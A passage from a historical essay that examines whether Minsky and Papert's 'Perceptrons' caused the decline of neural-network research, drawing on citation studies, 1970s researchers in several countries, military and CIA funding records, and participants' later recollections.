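Textbooks were often more careful about layers than about the association units. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (1995), which became the standard introduction to AI, uses the example of a two-input perceptron that cannot learn to recognize when its inputs differ. It says that the results did not apply to multilayer networks, but adds that funding for neural networks soon dwindled to almost nothing. A student would learn that the theorems were narrow and that a collapse followed them, but nothing about the laboratories that had left the field by 1966. Lehigh University's library exhibit omits any condition about layers and credits *Perceptrons* with making neural networks temporarily unpopular.

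The 2017 blog post, written by someone who had worked through the proofs, gives a good account of Block's complaint. But its opening summary describes a limit on the number of association units, with some tasks needing "an unmanageably large number" of them, whereas the theorems limit how many points each unit examines.

Minsky compared the book to the *Necronomicon*, the fictional book in H. P. Lovecraft's stories that many people know about and few have read. The comparison fits the history of the XOR summary fairly well, since the XOR example takes a minute to explain and the proof about connectedness takes several pages.

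### Counting publications

In *Neurons spike back* (2018), Cardon, Cointet and Mazières tried to measure the rivalry using Web of Science, a database of academic publications and the works they cite. They built two collections in February 2018 by searching for characteristic terms.

| | Connectionist collection | Symbolic collection |
|---|---|---|
| Publications | 106,278 | 65,522 |
| Some of the search terms | perceptron, artificial neural network, deep learning, backprop, Hopfield network, Boltzmann machine | expert system, knowledge representation, theorem prover, minimax, search tree, LISP, Prolog |

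"Connectionist" is a common name for the neural-network approach. For each period, Cardon and colleagues counted the cited publications in each collection, divided both counts by the total number of publications in the database, and plotted the ratio of the two from 1935 to 2005. The total cancels out of the ratio, but dividing by it makes the separate curves for the two collections easier to compare over time, because the database grew enormously.

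The full French article, *La revanche des neurones*, describes the neural-network side as leading during the early years of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Cardon and colleagues date the start of symbolic AI's dominance to the early 1960s in one passage and the mid-1960s in another. They date its end to the early or mid-1990s. By either starting date, symbolic AI was ahead at least three or four years before *Perceptrons* was published.

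The plot does not count what researchers published each year. The network side leads in the 1940s, before Rosenblatt had coined the word "perceptron", almost certainly because later papers cite older ones, such as McCulloch and Pitts's of 1943. If so, the curve for the 1960s shows how much work from that decade later authors in each camp still cited, which is why Cardon and colleagues call it a measure of academic influence. Most of those authors wrote long afterwards. In 1995, a paper on LISP might well cite McCarthy's original description of the language, but nobody needed to cite a progress report on the Minos machine. This difference in citation would lower the neural-network curve for the 1960s even if the two camps had been equally busy.

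The ratio of neural-network to symbolic works can fall because neural-network research shrinks or because symbolic research grows. Suppose the collections cite 100 neural-network works from 1960 and 100 from 1968, while the number of symbolic works rises from 50 to 200. The ratio falls from 2 to 0.5, although work on neural networks has not declined. Symbolic AI was growing quickly in the 1960s, so its growth must explain at least part of the change. The date of the crossover is therefore better evidence for when symbolic AI pulled ahead than for when neural-network research shrank.

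The search terms also bring in some unrelated papers, because "minimax" is a standard term in statistics and economics, and "lisp" is also the name of a speech defect. The search can miss relevant papers too, because it counts "neural network" only when it appears with a word such as "artificial", "deep" or "recurrent".

For a second analysis, Cardon and colleagues collected 27,656 publications that mention artificial intelligence and mapped the 100 authors they cite most, linking authors who are often cited together. A clustering program divided the map into two groups, one with Minsky, McCarthy, Newell and Simon and the other with Rumelhart, Hinton and LeCun. The map confirms that the two camps had separate literatures, but it doesn't show when they split because it covers the whole period at once.

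Despite these reservations, the study counts against the usual account. The crossover agrees with Newell's date of 1965 for the division between the camps, and it does not depend on anyone's memory of the period. However, it is not fully independent of the usual account, because people choose whom to cite partly from the histories they have read.

Cardon and colleagues' narrative does not fit well with their own plot. They write that Minsky and Papert targeted a reduced, one-layer perceptron and showed that neural networks could not compute XOR and so had no future. They say the book's effect was final and that researchers abandoned neural networks after Rosenblatt's death in 1971. Theirs is a scholarly history that cites Olazaran, yet it gives the short version of the theorem. An engineering survey, *Perceptrons, past and present*, likewise says that engineering development of such networks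 was "virtually abandoned in 1970". That date fits the book's publication better than the laboratories' history, since the SRI group and Widrow had moved to other work by about 1966.

### Work under other names

A search for "perceptron" in the literature of the 1960s will miss much of the research on the same mathematics. Engineers who designed digital circuits studied threshold units under the names "threshold logic", "majority logic" or "voting logic". They called perceptron learning "single-threshold-element synthesis by iteration" and the design of a network of such units "network synthesis".

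The largest change of name was in signal processing, where few of the engineers who used Widrow's learning rule would have called their subject neural networks. Mycielski noted in 1972 that variants of the perceptron learning theorem had led to equalizers, filters that correct distortion, which had tripled the capacity of some communication channels. So the single-layer perceptron was becoming commercially useful in the years when the field bearing its name disappeared. Amari's 1967 paper on training by gradient steps had "adaptive pattern classifiers" in its title, and much work of the 1970s was called "associative memory" or "self-organization".

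One way around the problem is to follow people instead of words. Christen's citation study of how information theory and cybernetics entered neuroscience used the standard citation database but identified communities and leading scientists from conferences. Olazaran also uses conferences as a rough sign of activity, and names three important ones on self-organizing systems, in 1959, 1960 and 1962. He chose them to show how active the early period was, so they don't prove that such meetings became rarer afterwards. A researcher would learn more about the decline by following the speakers at the 1962 meeting through the next fifteen years than from any keyword search.

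### The 1970s, country by country

Olazaran names twelve people who worked on neural networks and related topics in the 1970s, and says the list is incomplete. Five worked in Europe, five in the United States and two in Japan. He includes no one from the Soviet Union, so the table also lists three researchers who worked there.

| Country | Researchers | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | Shun'ichi Amari, Kunihiko Fukushima | networks with feedback; multilayer networks for vision |
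| Britain | David Willshaw, Igor Aleksander, Geoffrey Hinton | associative memory; networks of memory chips; vision |
| Finland | Teuvo Kohonen | associative memory |
| West Germany | Christoph von der Malsburg | development of the visual cortex |
| Soviet Union | Alexey Ivakhnenko, Vladimir Vapnik, Alexey Chervonenkis | polynomial networks; theory of learning from examples |
| United States | Stephen Grossberg, James Anderson, Leon Cooper, Michael Arbib, Jack Cowan | memory, learning and brain theory |

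Olazaran describes the period as a retreat from AI towards neuroscience and psychology. Few researchers kept looking for a way to correct hidden units from an error at the output, a problem that Rosenblatt, Widrow and the SRI group had failed to solve. Most studied learning rules that don't need an output error.

An associative memory is a network that, given one pattern, recalls another stored with it. Willshaw, Peter Buneman and Christopher Longuet-Higgins published a version from Edinburgh in 1969, the year of *Perceptrons*, and Mycielski's review of the book lists a later paper by the three. In 1972 Anderson in the United States and Kohonen in Finland separately described a version that, for each stored pair, multiplies the signals at the two ends of a connection and adds the product to the connection's weight.

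Suppose that the pattern (1, 1, 1, 1) should give +1 and the pattern (1, 1, −1, −1) should give −1. The first pair adds (1, 1, 1, 1) to the weights and the second adds (−1, −1, 1, 1), for a total of (0, 0, 2, 2). Presenting the patterns again gives sums of 4 and −4, which are the right answers multiplied by the number of inputs. Recall is perfect because multiplying the two patterns position by position and adding the products gives zero. If the products did not add up to zero, each pattern's answer would affect the other's sum.

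Each weight depends only on the two units it connects, so training doesn't require working out which weight caused a mistake. But the memory has one layer of adjustable weights, so all the limits of a single layer still apply. The researchers were interested in it mainly as a model of how a brain might spread a memory over many connections, so that losing a few does little harm.

Von der Malsburg, Grossberg and Fukushima studied competition between units, which can train hidden units without target outputs. In a simple version, two units receive signals from the left and right points of a picture, with weights of (0.6, 0.4) for the first unit and (0.4, 0.6) for the second. When only the left point is lit, the first unit wins because it has the larger weighted sum, and its weights move a tenth of the way towards the picture's values of (1, 0), to (0.64, 0.36). When only the right point is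 lit, the second unit wins and its weights move to (0.36, 0.64). After many pictures, each unit responds almost entirely to one point. Von der Malsburg showed in 1973 that a network of this general kind, when shown bars at different angles, develops units that each respond most strongly to a particular angle, as cells in the visual cortex do.

He and Willshaw then explained how orderly maps might form in the brain, with neighboring points of the retina connecting to neighboring nerve cells. Olazaran reports that Kohonen built on their idea in the early 1980s to develop a general learning method.

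Fukushima, who worked in the research laboratories of the Japanese broadcaster NHK, went furthest with multilayer networks. His cognitron of 1975 trained one layer after another by competition. In the neocognitron of 1980, he repeated every feature detector at each position of the retina and added units that respond when any of several neighboring copies responds. A digit could therefore move a little without changing the answer, which dealt with a known weakness of Rosenblatt's Mark I. But the competition rule strengthens units for frequent patterns whether or not the task needs them, so it did not solve credit assignment in general. In 1972, Amari described a feedback network that can settle into stored patterns, ten years before the physicist John Hopfield made such networks famous.

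Aleksander built networks in Britain from ordinary memory chips. Each chip might read eight points of the picture as an address and store a 1 there during training. To classify a new picture, the machine counted how many of each class's chips returned a 1 and chose the class with the highest count. With two classes, this is a perceptron of order at most 8 in Minsky and Papert's sense, so it cannot compute parity on a retina of more than eight points. That limit had little to do with recognizing faces, which one such machine, WISARD, did in the early 1980s.

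Soviet researchers kept working on learning from examples, partly under the name pattern recognition. Ivakhnenko's group in Kiev was still publishing on its polynomial networks in 1971. In Moscow the same year, Vapnik and Chervonenkis published a theory of when a machine that does well on its training examples will also do well on new ones. Rosenblatt's convergence theorem had left that question open. The answer depends on how many examples the machine can classify in every possible way. For a threshold unit with n inputs and an adjustable threshold, that number is n + 1, so it needs far fewer examples than a machine flexible enough to fit anything.

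### Whether distance from MIT helped

Olazaran thinks that research of this kind remained relatively strong in Europe. His main evidence is Sir James Lighthill's 1973 report on AI for Britain's Science Research Council. Lighthill divided the subject into advanced automation (including symbolic AI), computer-based research on the central nervous system, and robotics. He gave research on the nervous system as much attention as symbolic AI, and expected it to succeed if it stayed close to psychology and neurobiology. But that category included computer models in psychology as well as neural networks, and one official's division of the subject is weaker evidence than a publication count would be.

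The twelve names include as many Americans as Europeans, so they don't show a European lead. But Americans no longer stood out as they had in the early 1960s, when the best-known large machines were American. The Americans who built those machines had mostly moved to other subjects, while several of the Europeans and Japanese were starting out. A list of names remembered in the late 1980s also favors people whose ideas were useful by then.

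The work in Kiev and Moscow continued after Soviet publishers brought out a Russian translation of *Perceptrons* in 1971, six years after a translation of Rosenblatt's *Principles of Neurodynamics*. This is only weak evidence that the book's arguments were not enough to stop research, because Ivakhnenko's units were not threshold units, and Vapnik and Chervonenkis's work did not depend on perceptrons being able to tell whether a figure is connected.

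Researchers abroad differed in more than their distance from MIT. European and Japanese laboratories did not have to compete for researchers against symbolic AI groups as large as those ARPA funded. Fukushima's employer was interested in vision, and Soviet authorities had come to favor cybernetics after condemning it in the early 1950s. Many of the researchers also wanted to explain memory or the visual cortex, so a machine's failure at parity did not threaten their work. The same was true of Anderson and Cooper at Brown University, only an hour from MIT. Choice of subject is therefore a better explanation than country for who carried on.

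Two careers make it even harder to separate MIT from other institutions by their approach to AI. Longuet-Higgins had helped to develop associative memory in Edinburgh, but by the time Hinton became his student in 1972 he was turning to symbolic AI. According to Hinton, Longuet-Higgins had been impressed by a program by Terry Winograd of MIT that could discuss and move blocks in a simulated scene. Grossberg was a professor at MIT from 1967 to 1975 and published on neural networks throughout that time.

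## What the funding record shows

The US armed forces funded all three of the large American neural-network projects of the early 1960s: Rosenblatt's perceptrons, Widrow's Adalines and SRI's Minos machines. Most of the money for symbolic AI came from ARPA, a separate agency of the Defense Department. Several offices would therefore have had to take part in the transfer of funds from neural networks to symbolic AI that popular histories often place after *Perceptrons*. Some of those offices' decisions can be dated.

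| Work | Sponsor | Dates | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosenblatt's perceptrons | ONR, with Air Force help for the Mark I | from the late 1950s | reports; the amounts rest on memory |
| Widrow's Adalines | Army, Navy and Air Force jointly | 1960 | acknowledgments in his reports |
| Minos | US Army | April 1960 to January 1966 | contracts |
| Perceptrons for aerial photographs | Navy, then the CIA's photo center | Navy until about June 1963, CIA until 1966 | agency papers |
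| Symbolic AI at MIT, Carnegie and Stanford | mainly ARPA | from the early 1960s | agency history |
| SRI's robot Shakey | ARPA | from about 1966 | recollections |

### Who paid for which machines

Marshall Yovits, who managed the ONR's support for Rosenblatt, appeared with him at the 1958 press conference that made the perceptron famous. Yovits told Olazaran that a government office had to publicize its good projects to keep public support. The Air Force's Rome Air Development Center also helped fund the Mark I. In his early reports, Widrow acknowledged a contract that the ONR managed for all three services.

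The Army's contracts with SRI have the clearest dates. After a small study for the ONR, Charles Rosen won a contract from the Army Signal Corps that ran from April 1960 to May 1963, and a second ran from June 1963 to January 1966. The project's official name, "Graphical data processing research study and experimental investigation", mentions neither neurons nor learning. SRI also sought Air Force funding for theory, and Duda and Nilsson sent their 1965 request there.

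The US government created ARPA in 1958 in response to the Soviet satellite Sputnik. A 1975 history of the agency by Barber Associates, which Olazaran cites, dates its AI centers to the early 1960s, when the agency favored basic research. The sociologist James Fleck put ARPA's share of US funding for AI at about 75 percent for the ten years from 1964.

### Perceptrons for aerial photographs

Engineers at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo tried to adapt the perceptron to read aerial photographs. One of them, Albert Murray, wrote a 1960 report on the subject, and *perceptron* (Dobson and Mosteirin, 2025) reproduces a drawing from it. Murray's *Perceptron Applications in Photo Interpretation* (1961) describes preliminary experiments on this task with the Mark I. Rosenblatt had moved to Cornell's main campus in Ithaca in 1959, so the money for this work supported his former colleagues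 more than his own group.

The CIA became interested in the Perceptron because its photo interpreters could not keep up with the film from spy planes and satellites. *Undercover Algorithm* (O'Connor, 2022) traces the story through declassified papers of the National Photographic Interpretation Center, which the CIA ran. The center's director, Arthur Lundahl, estimated that his staff had worked 200,000 hours of overtime in one building. In March 1963 he learned that the Navy was withdrawing its money from the Perceptron, and asked his head of research, John Cain, whether it was "something we want to support".

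Cain's staff attended a briefing on the Perceptron eight days later, and another that week on Conflex, a rival machine. According to the CIA's *REPORT ON PERCEPTRON ((Sanitized)AND CONFLEX(Sanitized)) CONCERNING AUTOMATED IMAGE RECOGNITION* (1963), one of the two efforts would end in June because the Navy could no longer fund it. Censors blacked out the contractor's name, but this must have been the Perceptron, because the Air Force was paying for Conflex. The staff described the work as careful, fundamental research that would probably be slow to produce usable equipment, but they expected valuable results if it continued.

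A system design filed with the report shows that a perceptron could do only a small part of the task. A program on an IBM 704 first had to find the objects in the photograph. It compared the brightness of each point with the average brightness of a square frame of points around it, and marked the point as part of an object if the difference was large enough, usually at least two standard deviations of the brightness within the frame.

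Detection depended heavily on the size of the frame. In one test photograph, a frame 8 points wide broke buildings into pieces, one 16 points wide showed them well, and one 32 points wide merged them. But only the largest frame found a seaplane ramp. Other programs then had to isolate each object and standardize it before a pattern recognizer could name it. The designers considered detection, the figure-and-background problem that had baffled Rosenblatt, by far the hardest part.

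Cain hired the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory to help his center. The CIA was still studying the Perceptron after the Navy's money was due to end. *Artificial Worlds and Perceptronic Objects* (Irwin, 2024) reproduces a slide from a July 1963 CIA report on it. But in January 1966 the photo center awarded a new contract for automatic target recognition that left the Perceptron out. The officials who justified the contract reviewed several other systems, including Minos II, and found "serious deficiencies" for operational use in all of them.

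O'Connor's own archival evidence is evidence against his claim that Minsky and Papert's book caused government funding for perceptrons to go dormant. The Navy withdrew from the photographic work six years before the book came out, and the CIA's photo center dropped the Perceptron three years before. In 1967, the ONR administered the transfer of the Mark I to the Smithsonian Institution.

### Denicoff's figures and O'Brien's

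Marvin Denicoff worked at the ONR from the mid-1950s to the early 1980s and sometimes funded AI projects jointly with ARPA. He told Olazaran that in the 1960s the ONR could offer about $40,000 to $50,000, while ARPA could offer hundreds of thousands of dollars or even millions. An ONR grant could buy a PDP-8 minicomputer, but an IBM 704 would have cost 40 years of such grants. The best-known figures for Rosenblatt's own grants come from two people who disagree.

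Richard O'Brien headed Cornell's Division of Biological Sciences, where Rosenblatt worked from 1966. At a tribute in July 1971, shortly after Rosenblatt's death, O'Brien said that only a few years earlier Rosenblatt had received "hundreds of thousands of dollars a year" from agencies that believed in his work. O'Brien was speaking much closer to the events than Denicoff, whom Olazaran interviewed in about 1989. But Denicoff had worked for the sponsor, while O'Brien was speaking at a memorial and had little reason to check the financial records.

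If O'Brien meant at least $200,000 a year, Rosenblatt would have needed four grants of $50,000 at once. He could have come closer to that with money from several agencies, and O'Brien did speak of agencies in the plural. Rosenblatt also had projects on memory and astronomy, so O'Brien may have been counting money for more than perceptrons. Or O'Brien may have mistaken a total for a yearly sum, since $50,000 a year for four years also comes to $200,000.

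Denicoff's range may also be too low for the early years. In 1958 the Navy expected to pay $100,000 for a purpose-built perceptron, although that would be only $50,000 a year if spread over the two years before the Mark I's public demonstration. Without a full list of Rosenblatt's contracts, with amounts and dates, the most precise estimate the evidence supports is about $50,000 a year from the ONR, and possibly much more in total.

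The two men also describe different events. Denicoff said that Rosenblatt failed to get *more* money "well before" the book, and added "that I know for a fact". O'Brien said that Rosenblatt lost money he already had. Both could be right if Rosenblatt's support stopped growing in the mid-1960s and shrank late in the decade.

### What sponsors had decided before 1969

Denicoff's explanation was that Rosenblatt did not offer a large practical payoff. He described the work as traditional science and said that neither ARPA nor the National Science Foundation gave Rosenblatt the sums he needed. He also theorized that a new field makes 80 or 90 percent of its progress within a few years, after which progress is slow and sponsors move their money to something newer. He said researchers always think that one more year or one more million dollars would have been enough.

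Yovits was even more doubtful about a bigger machine, which he thought would have been pointless with the components then available. He recalled that researchers were losing interest because the perceptron had worked "in a simple way" but seemed to have no future. Yovits had supported Rosenblatt and still spoke warmly of him, so he had no obvious reason to play down the work. But he was also defending the ONR's choices, and both men knew by 1989 that neural networks had made a comeback.

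The end of the Minos contract is better evidence of when the funding stopped than of why. The sponsor may have refused to renew it, or the researchers may not have asked. The SRI group was already preparing to switch to robots. Rosen recalled that some of the people he had to persuade at ARPA "didn't like perceptrons" and held the group's background against it. If he was right, by about 1966 perceptrons already had a bad reputation among some of the people deciding on ARPA funding.

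Minsky could have contributed to that reputation, since he had published objections to perceptrons in 1961 and ARPA was supporting his laboratory. The book came too late to cause these early decisions, but its arguments could have influenced them. Showing that they did would require evidence of what Minsky told ARPA or what ARPA staff had read. Rosen did not say why the people he dealt with disliked perceptrons, and they could have formed the same opinion from the machines' results.

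### Security clearance, budgets and demands for results

Rosenblatt never received a security clearance. Yovits attributed this to Rosenblatt's involvement in a peace movement during the Korean War, when accusations of left-wing sympathies could end a career in defense research. The ONR funded him anyway. The CIA's 1963 briefing on the Perceptron was unclassified, so even discussing that military use did not require a clearance. Not having one probably kept Rosenblatt out of some secret projects and made him a less convenient partner. But he also lacked a clearance when his support was strongest, so this cannot by itself explain why his support fell.

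US spending on science grew exceptionally fast after Sputnik, then slowed from about 1965. Olazaran takes this date from David Dickson, a historian of science policy, who also describes growing pressure for practical results from the mid-1960s. In the early years the ONR was known for giving universities money with few conditions, which suited a project whose leader was more interested in how brains work than in selling a product. As budgets tightened, new proposals had to compete with projects that already had money, and sponsors needed a stronger reason to expand a small project.

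But slower growth affected every field, and ARPA was still giving symbolic AI large sums. Military uses may help explain why some projects did better than others. Pamela McCorduck, a historian of AI, reports Rosen's recollection that a Defense Department official supported his robot project at SRI in the hope that it would lead to a mechanical spy. Rosen thought this a foolish reason, but it gave the official a military use to cite. Rosenblatt was trying to explain perception and memory, and had less to offer the military.

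### The Mansfield Amendment and Rosenblatt's last years

In 1969, the year *Perceptrons* came out, Congress attached the Mansfield Amendment to the Defense Department's budget for 1970. According to Dickson, it allowed support only for research directly relevant to a military need. O'Brien called Rosenblatt a victim of the amendment and said that his money "melted like summer snow" within a few years. But Rosenblatt died in July 1971, about two years after the budget year began, so if the decline took several years, some of it must have come before the amendment.

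Perceptrons were only part of Rosenblatt's work by then. From 1966 he studied whether injecting untrained rats with brain extract from trained ones could transfer learned behavior. Other researchers had reported large effects, but his experiments showed that any real effect was very small. He also worked on a way to detect planets around other stars and built an observatory behind his house. O'Brien told Olazaran that until his final years Rosenblatt kept simulating and building perceptrons, including Tobermory, which filled a large room.

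The effects of the book and the amendment are hard to separate because each gave sponsors a reason to refuse perceptron research in 1970. An official who had read Minsky and Papert might doubt that the machines would work, while one applying the amendment might doubt that they had a military use. The two reasons could also strengthen each other, since a method's military value is harder to justify when leading experts think the method has no future. A drop in Rosenblatt's grants after 1969 would therefore not show which reason was decisive, or whether either was.

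The rat experiments may help show whether the amendment or the book caused the loss of funding. The amendment threatened military money for any research without a clear military use, while a book about perceptrons gave nobody a reason to stop funding work on brain extracts. O'Brien described a general loss of money, which fits the amendment better. But he did not say which projects lost it, and Olazaran reports that the ONR continued to fund small projects such as the work on memory. Grants from civilian agencies would be a better test, because the amendment covered only the Defense Department. If such an agency had supported perceptrons until 1969 and then stopped, the book would be a more likely cause.

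No known contract, agency memo or sponsor's recollection gives *Perceptrons* as a reason for refusing or ending a grant. Most of the funding decisions with known dates came before the book, and Denicoff mentioned it only to say that Rosenblatt's difficulties had started earlier. A refusal letter from 1969 or 1970 that cited Minsky and Papert would be strong evidence for the usual account, and one may still turn up in an archive. Officials can also act on a book's reputation without writing it down, so the lack of a written record is weaker evidence than a stated reason would be.

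In other cases, the funding record does show expert criticism followed by cuts. In 1966 a committee of the US National Research Council reported that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation. The government had spent about $20 million on the subject, and most of the support then stopped. The committee's job was to advise on the program, whereas Minsky and Papert wrote for scientists and recommended no particular cut.

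When Rosenblatt died, perceptrons lost their best-known advocate and probably most of their remaining chance of a new grant. Yovits said that the ONR's small programs supported "key scientists", and a program of that kind depends heavily on the person in charge. Rosenblatt's death ended the largest surviving American effort of the three, but the departures from SRI and Widrow's laboratory came earlier and had other causes.

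### The cuts to symbolic AI in the 1970s

Symbolic AI lost funding later, for reasons that had little to do with perceptrons. In Britain, Lighthill criticized the field in a 1973 report for failing to reach its grand objectives. One of his main complaints was the combinatorial explosion, the rapid growth in the number of possibilities a program may have to search. If a robot can choose among ten actions at each step, there are ten billion sequences of ten steps. A program that works in a room with a few blocks may therefore be useless in an ordinary house. John McCarthy replied that AI researchers had known about the problem from the beginning.

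British support for AI fell sharply after Lighthill's report, especially in robotics, and only a few universities, including Edinburgh, Essex and Sussex, continued substantial work. Large-scale support returned in 1983 with the government's Alvey program. Lighthill was, if anything, less critical of the area that included neural networks than of robotics.

In the United States, ARPA stopped growing in the late 1960s, during the Vietnam War, and its managers began looking more closely at military benefits. By the early 1970s they wanted research tied to particular missions. They cut funding for Shakey, the robot that had replaced neural networks at SRI, and for robotics more generally. Olazaran connects these cuts with Lighthill's report, but the pressure on ARPA had begun several years earlier.

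ARPA's AI contracts were much larger than Rosenblatt's funding. Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher, recalled hearing that some ARPA staff wanted to teach AI researchers a lesson by cutting contracts of $2 million a year to almost nothing. A contract of that size was worth 40 of the larger ONR grants in Denicoff's account. Moravec blamed his colleagues for promising too much in one proposal and then feeling obliged to promise even more in the next. His story is secondhand, but it describes ARPA as disappointed by symbolic AI after a decade of generous support, which it never gave Rosenblatt.

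People usually date the first AI winter from about 1974 to 1980. By 1974, SRI and Widrow had been out of neural networks for eight years, and Rosenblatt had been dead for three. Symbolic AI was still expanding while the neural-network groups were breaking up. Minsky and Papert's theorems also gave ARPA no reason to cut funding for a robot that used symbolic planning. The course notes that blame the XOR theorem in part for the first AI winter therefore treat two declines as one, though they happened at different times and mostly affected different people.

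Even the later slump was narrower than its name suggests. The historian Thomas Haigh found that SIGART, the main American AI association, had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and about 3,500 by the middle of 1978. Membership doesn't measure grants, and many members may have had little money for research. But the large laboratories that lost contracts were only a small part of a field that was still attracting people. In the mid-1960s, by contrast, two of the three main American neural-network groups had left their field.

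## What participants remembered, and how sociologists explain the outcome

The funding record leaves the influence of *Perceptrons* uncertain, but people on both sides of the dispute later described how the book had affected them. Most of these accounts come from interviews Olazaran conducted in the United States in the autumn of 1989. Rosenblatt and his colleague Block had died by then, so their accounts are missing. Neural networks had also come back into favor, which gave Minsky a reason to play down any harm the book had done, and gave the people who had built early networks a reason to say that its criticisms never applied to their work.

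### The press claims of 1958

Short histories often blame Rosenblatt's exaggerations for the hostility he met. Olazaran quotes one from 1988 that says overselling the perceptron set the whole field back. After the Navy's demonstration in July 1958, *The New York Times* opened its first story with a computer that the Navy expected to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". Further down, Rosenblatt said only that it would be possible in principle to build brains that reproduced themselves on an assembly line and were conscious, so the opening sentence had turned a remark about what was possible into a forecast.

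In the newspaper's second story, Rosenblatt himself predicted that later perceptrons would recognize people and call out their names. He said that printed pages, handwriting and spoken commands were within reach, and that translating speech into another language would take one more difficult step. The Mark I learned to recognize printed letters but was far from doing any of the rest.

In the much more modest demonstration, the computer had to determine whether a square was on the left or the right of the picture, and it did so correctly in 97 of 100 trials. A single threshold unit connected straight to the retina could do this with a weight of +1 for every point on the left and −1 for every point on the right. A square of 16 points gives a sum of 16 on one side and −16 on the other. Any other figure of the same area gives the same sums, so the machine did not have to recognize a square. But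 Olazaran goes too far in saying that the perceptron could not have told squares from triangles in random positions, because Rosenblatt's later simulations learned to do this when trained on shapes in every part of the retina.

In December 1958 *The New Yorker* called the perceptron the first serious rival to the human brain. In the part of the article that Dobson and Mosteirin reprint, the reporter asks what the machine is not capable of, and Rosenblatt answers love, hope, despair and "human nature, in short". He later complained that the popular press had behaved like "a pack of happy bloodhounds", citing an Oklahoma headline about a Frankenstein monster. The complaint was fair, but he was partly responsible. In a 1959 article he wrote that "we have a machine which is capable of having original ideas", though his technical reports listed the machine's weaknesses at length.

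Exaggeration alone is a poor explanation for the decline. The Army's first Minos contract began in April 1960, almost two years after the headlines, so at least one sponsor was still willing to fund the work. Symbolic AI also had embarrassing publicity. In 1970 a *Life* magazine article on SRI's robot Shakey quoted Minsky as predicting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it. Charles Rosen, who led the SRI group, thought much of the article was rubbish but told Olazaran that it had brought the group "a lot of notoriety". Olazaran suspects that it also helped with funding. If it did, the benefit was brief, because ARPA cut Shakey's funding soon afterwards.

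### Rosenblatt and Minsky

Rosenblatt and Minsky had known each other since they were teenagers at the Bronx High School of Science. In the late 1950s and early 1960s they argued in public at scientific conferences. Pamela McCorduck, who interviewed many AI researchers for her 1979 history, reported that people remembered the quarrels as "great spectator sport". The best evidence from the time is Rosenblatt's preface to *Principles of Neurodynamics*, where he wrote that scientists had disagreed about the value of the perceptron since 1957 and took this as a sign that he needed to explain his aims better.

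In 1981, Minsky described his argument with Rosenblatt to Jeremy Bernstein of *The New Yorker*. He said that at first he did not believe Rosenblatt's claim that a perceptron would always learn a task it was able to perform. When the claim turned out to be correct, he "started to worry about what such a machine could not do", the question he and Papert took up in *Perceptrons*.

Rosen gave Olazaran a more personal explanation. He thought Minsky was upset that an "upstart" was becoming famous in a field Minsky had abandoned after little success. Rosen was guessing at Minsky's feelings, and he had led a project Minsky considered a waste of time. Rosen also said that Minsky "knocked the hell out of our perceptron business", but he did not name a contract or a colleague that SRI lost as a result.

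Rosenblatt's personality divided people too. An unnamed scientist told McCorduck that Rosenblatt was "a press agent's dream" and "a real medicine man". Leon Harmon, an early computer operator, was still angry that he had found a perceptron in the Smithsonian beside von Neumann's computer. W. W. Bledsoe, a computer scientist at the University of Texas, said that Rosenblatt irritated many people but charmed at least as many.

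Dobson and Mosteirin, whose 2025 book combines poems with a biographical study, accuse McCorduck of adopting the attitudes of symbolic AI and trying to erase Rosenblatt from its history. They are right that McCorduck gave him only about two pages and quoted his critics prominently. But she also printed Bledsoe's tribute and reported that people at SRI still spoke of Rosenblatt with respect and affection. Dobson and Mosteirin are themselves sympathetic to Rosenblatt, and present his life as an example of courage. They drew on interviews with his friends and on his family's papers. These sources help correct the caricature of Rosenblatt as a showman, but friends from his private life are less likely to know why a sponsor turned him down.

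### The making of the book, 1963 to 1969

Papert, a South African mathematician, had studied learning with the psychologist Jean Piaget in Geneva before moving to MIT in 1963. He and Minsky had first met at a conference where, by coincidence, they gave very similar papers on what machines like the perceptron could do.

Accounts differ on when Minsky and Papert began the book. Olazaran says they decided to write it around the time Papert arrived. Minsky told him in 1989 that by 1965 people were worried because they wanted money for bigger machines but "didn't seem to be going anywhere", and that he and Papert worked out their theory then. Bernstein wrote that they worked on their ideas for four years, which also suggests a start in 1965. They may have discussed the subject from 1963 and started the hard mathematics later. If Minsky's date is right, they began the main work when SRI was already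 planning its move to robots.

McCorduck reported that Minsky and Papert laid out the book after about three years and then found loose ends that delayed it further. The connectedness theorem was one cause of delay. They were convinced that perceptrons could not recognize connected figures, but they needed many months to prove it. Papert recalled that they sometimes took years to settle whether an intuition was true or seriously flawed.

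According to Olazaran, the early network researchers he interviewed confirmed that Minsky's criticisms had affected the field by the mid-1960s, before *Perceptrons* was published. Those criticisms cannot all have been the theorems in the book, since Minsky and Papert were still looking for some of the proofs. In the early 1960s Minsky could instead rely on the objections he had published in 1961. The main theorems first appeared in print in 1967, after SRI and Widrow had changed direction. None of the researchers Olazaran quotes mentions reading a draft.

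Minsky and Papert explained their motives in the book. They felt a "therapeutic compulsion" to dispel what they called a holistic misconception, the idea that a network stores what it learns everywhere at once, so that nobody needs to ask which part does what. They thought this idea had already misled biologists and psychologists, and they disliked the "mystique" it gave to perceptrons.

Bernstein's profile gives a harsher motive, saying that Minsky and Papert set out to "kill the perceptron, or, at least, to establish its limitations". Olazaran treats the phrase as Minsky's rhetoric, but the words are Bernstein's. Bernstein does say Minsky felt that this was a sort of social service for AI researchers.

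### What the participants said afterwards

| Year | Speaker | Recollection | What the speaker had at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1981 | Minsky | The book "put a stop to" papers on perceptrons. | Neural networks were out of favor, so this was a success. |
| 1988 | Papert | There was some hostility, but AI researchers misused the book. | The revival had made the book look mistaken. |
| 1988 | Minsky | He reportedly regretted the book's chilling effect. | He was at a neural-network conference. |
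| 1989 | Minsky | Perceptrons were "really dead" by the mid-1960s. | An earlier death makes the book less responsible. |
| 1989 | Rosen | Minsky's criticism hurt SRI's work. | He had led the Minos project. |
| 1989 | Widrow | The book's results were "pretty much irrelevant". | He had become a leader of the revived field. |
| 1989 | Grossberg | Minsky and Papert were hostile and discouraged everyone. | He wanted credit for his early discoveries. |
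| 2011 | Minsky | A "false rumor" spread that networks had overcome the limits. | He was defending the book's importance. |

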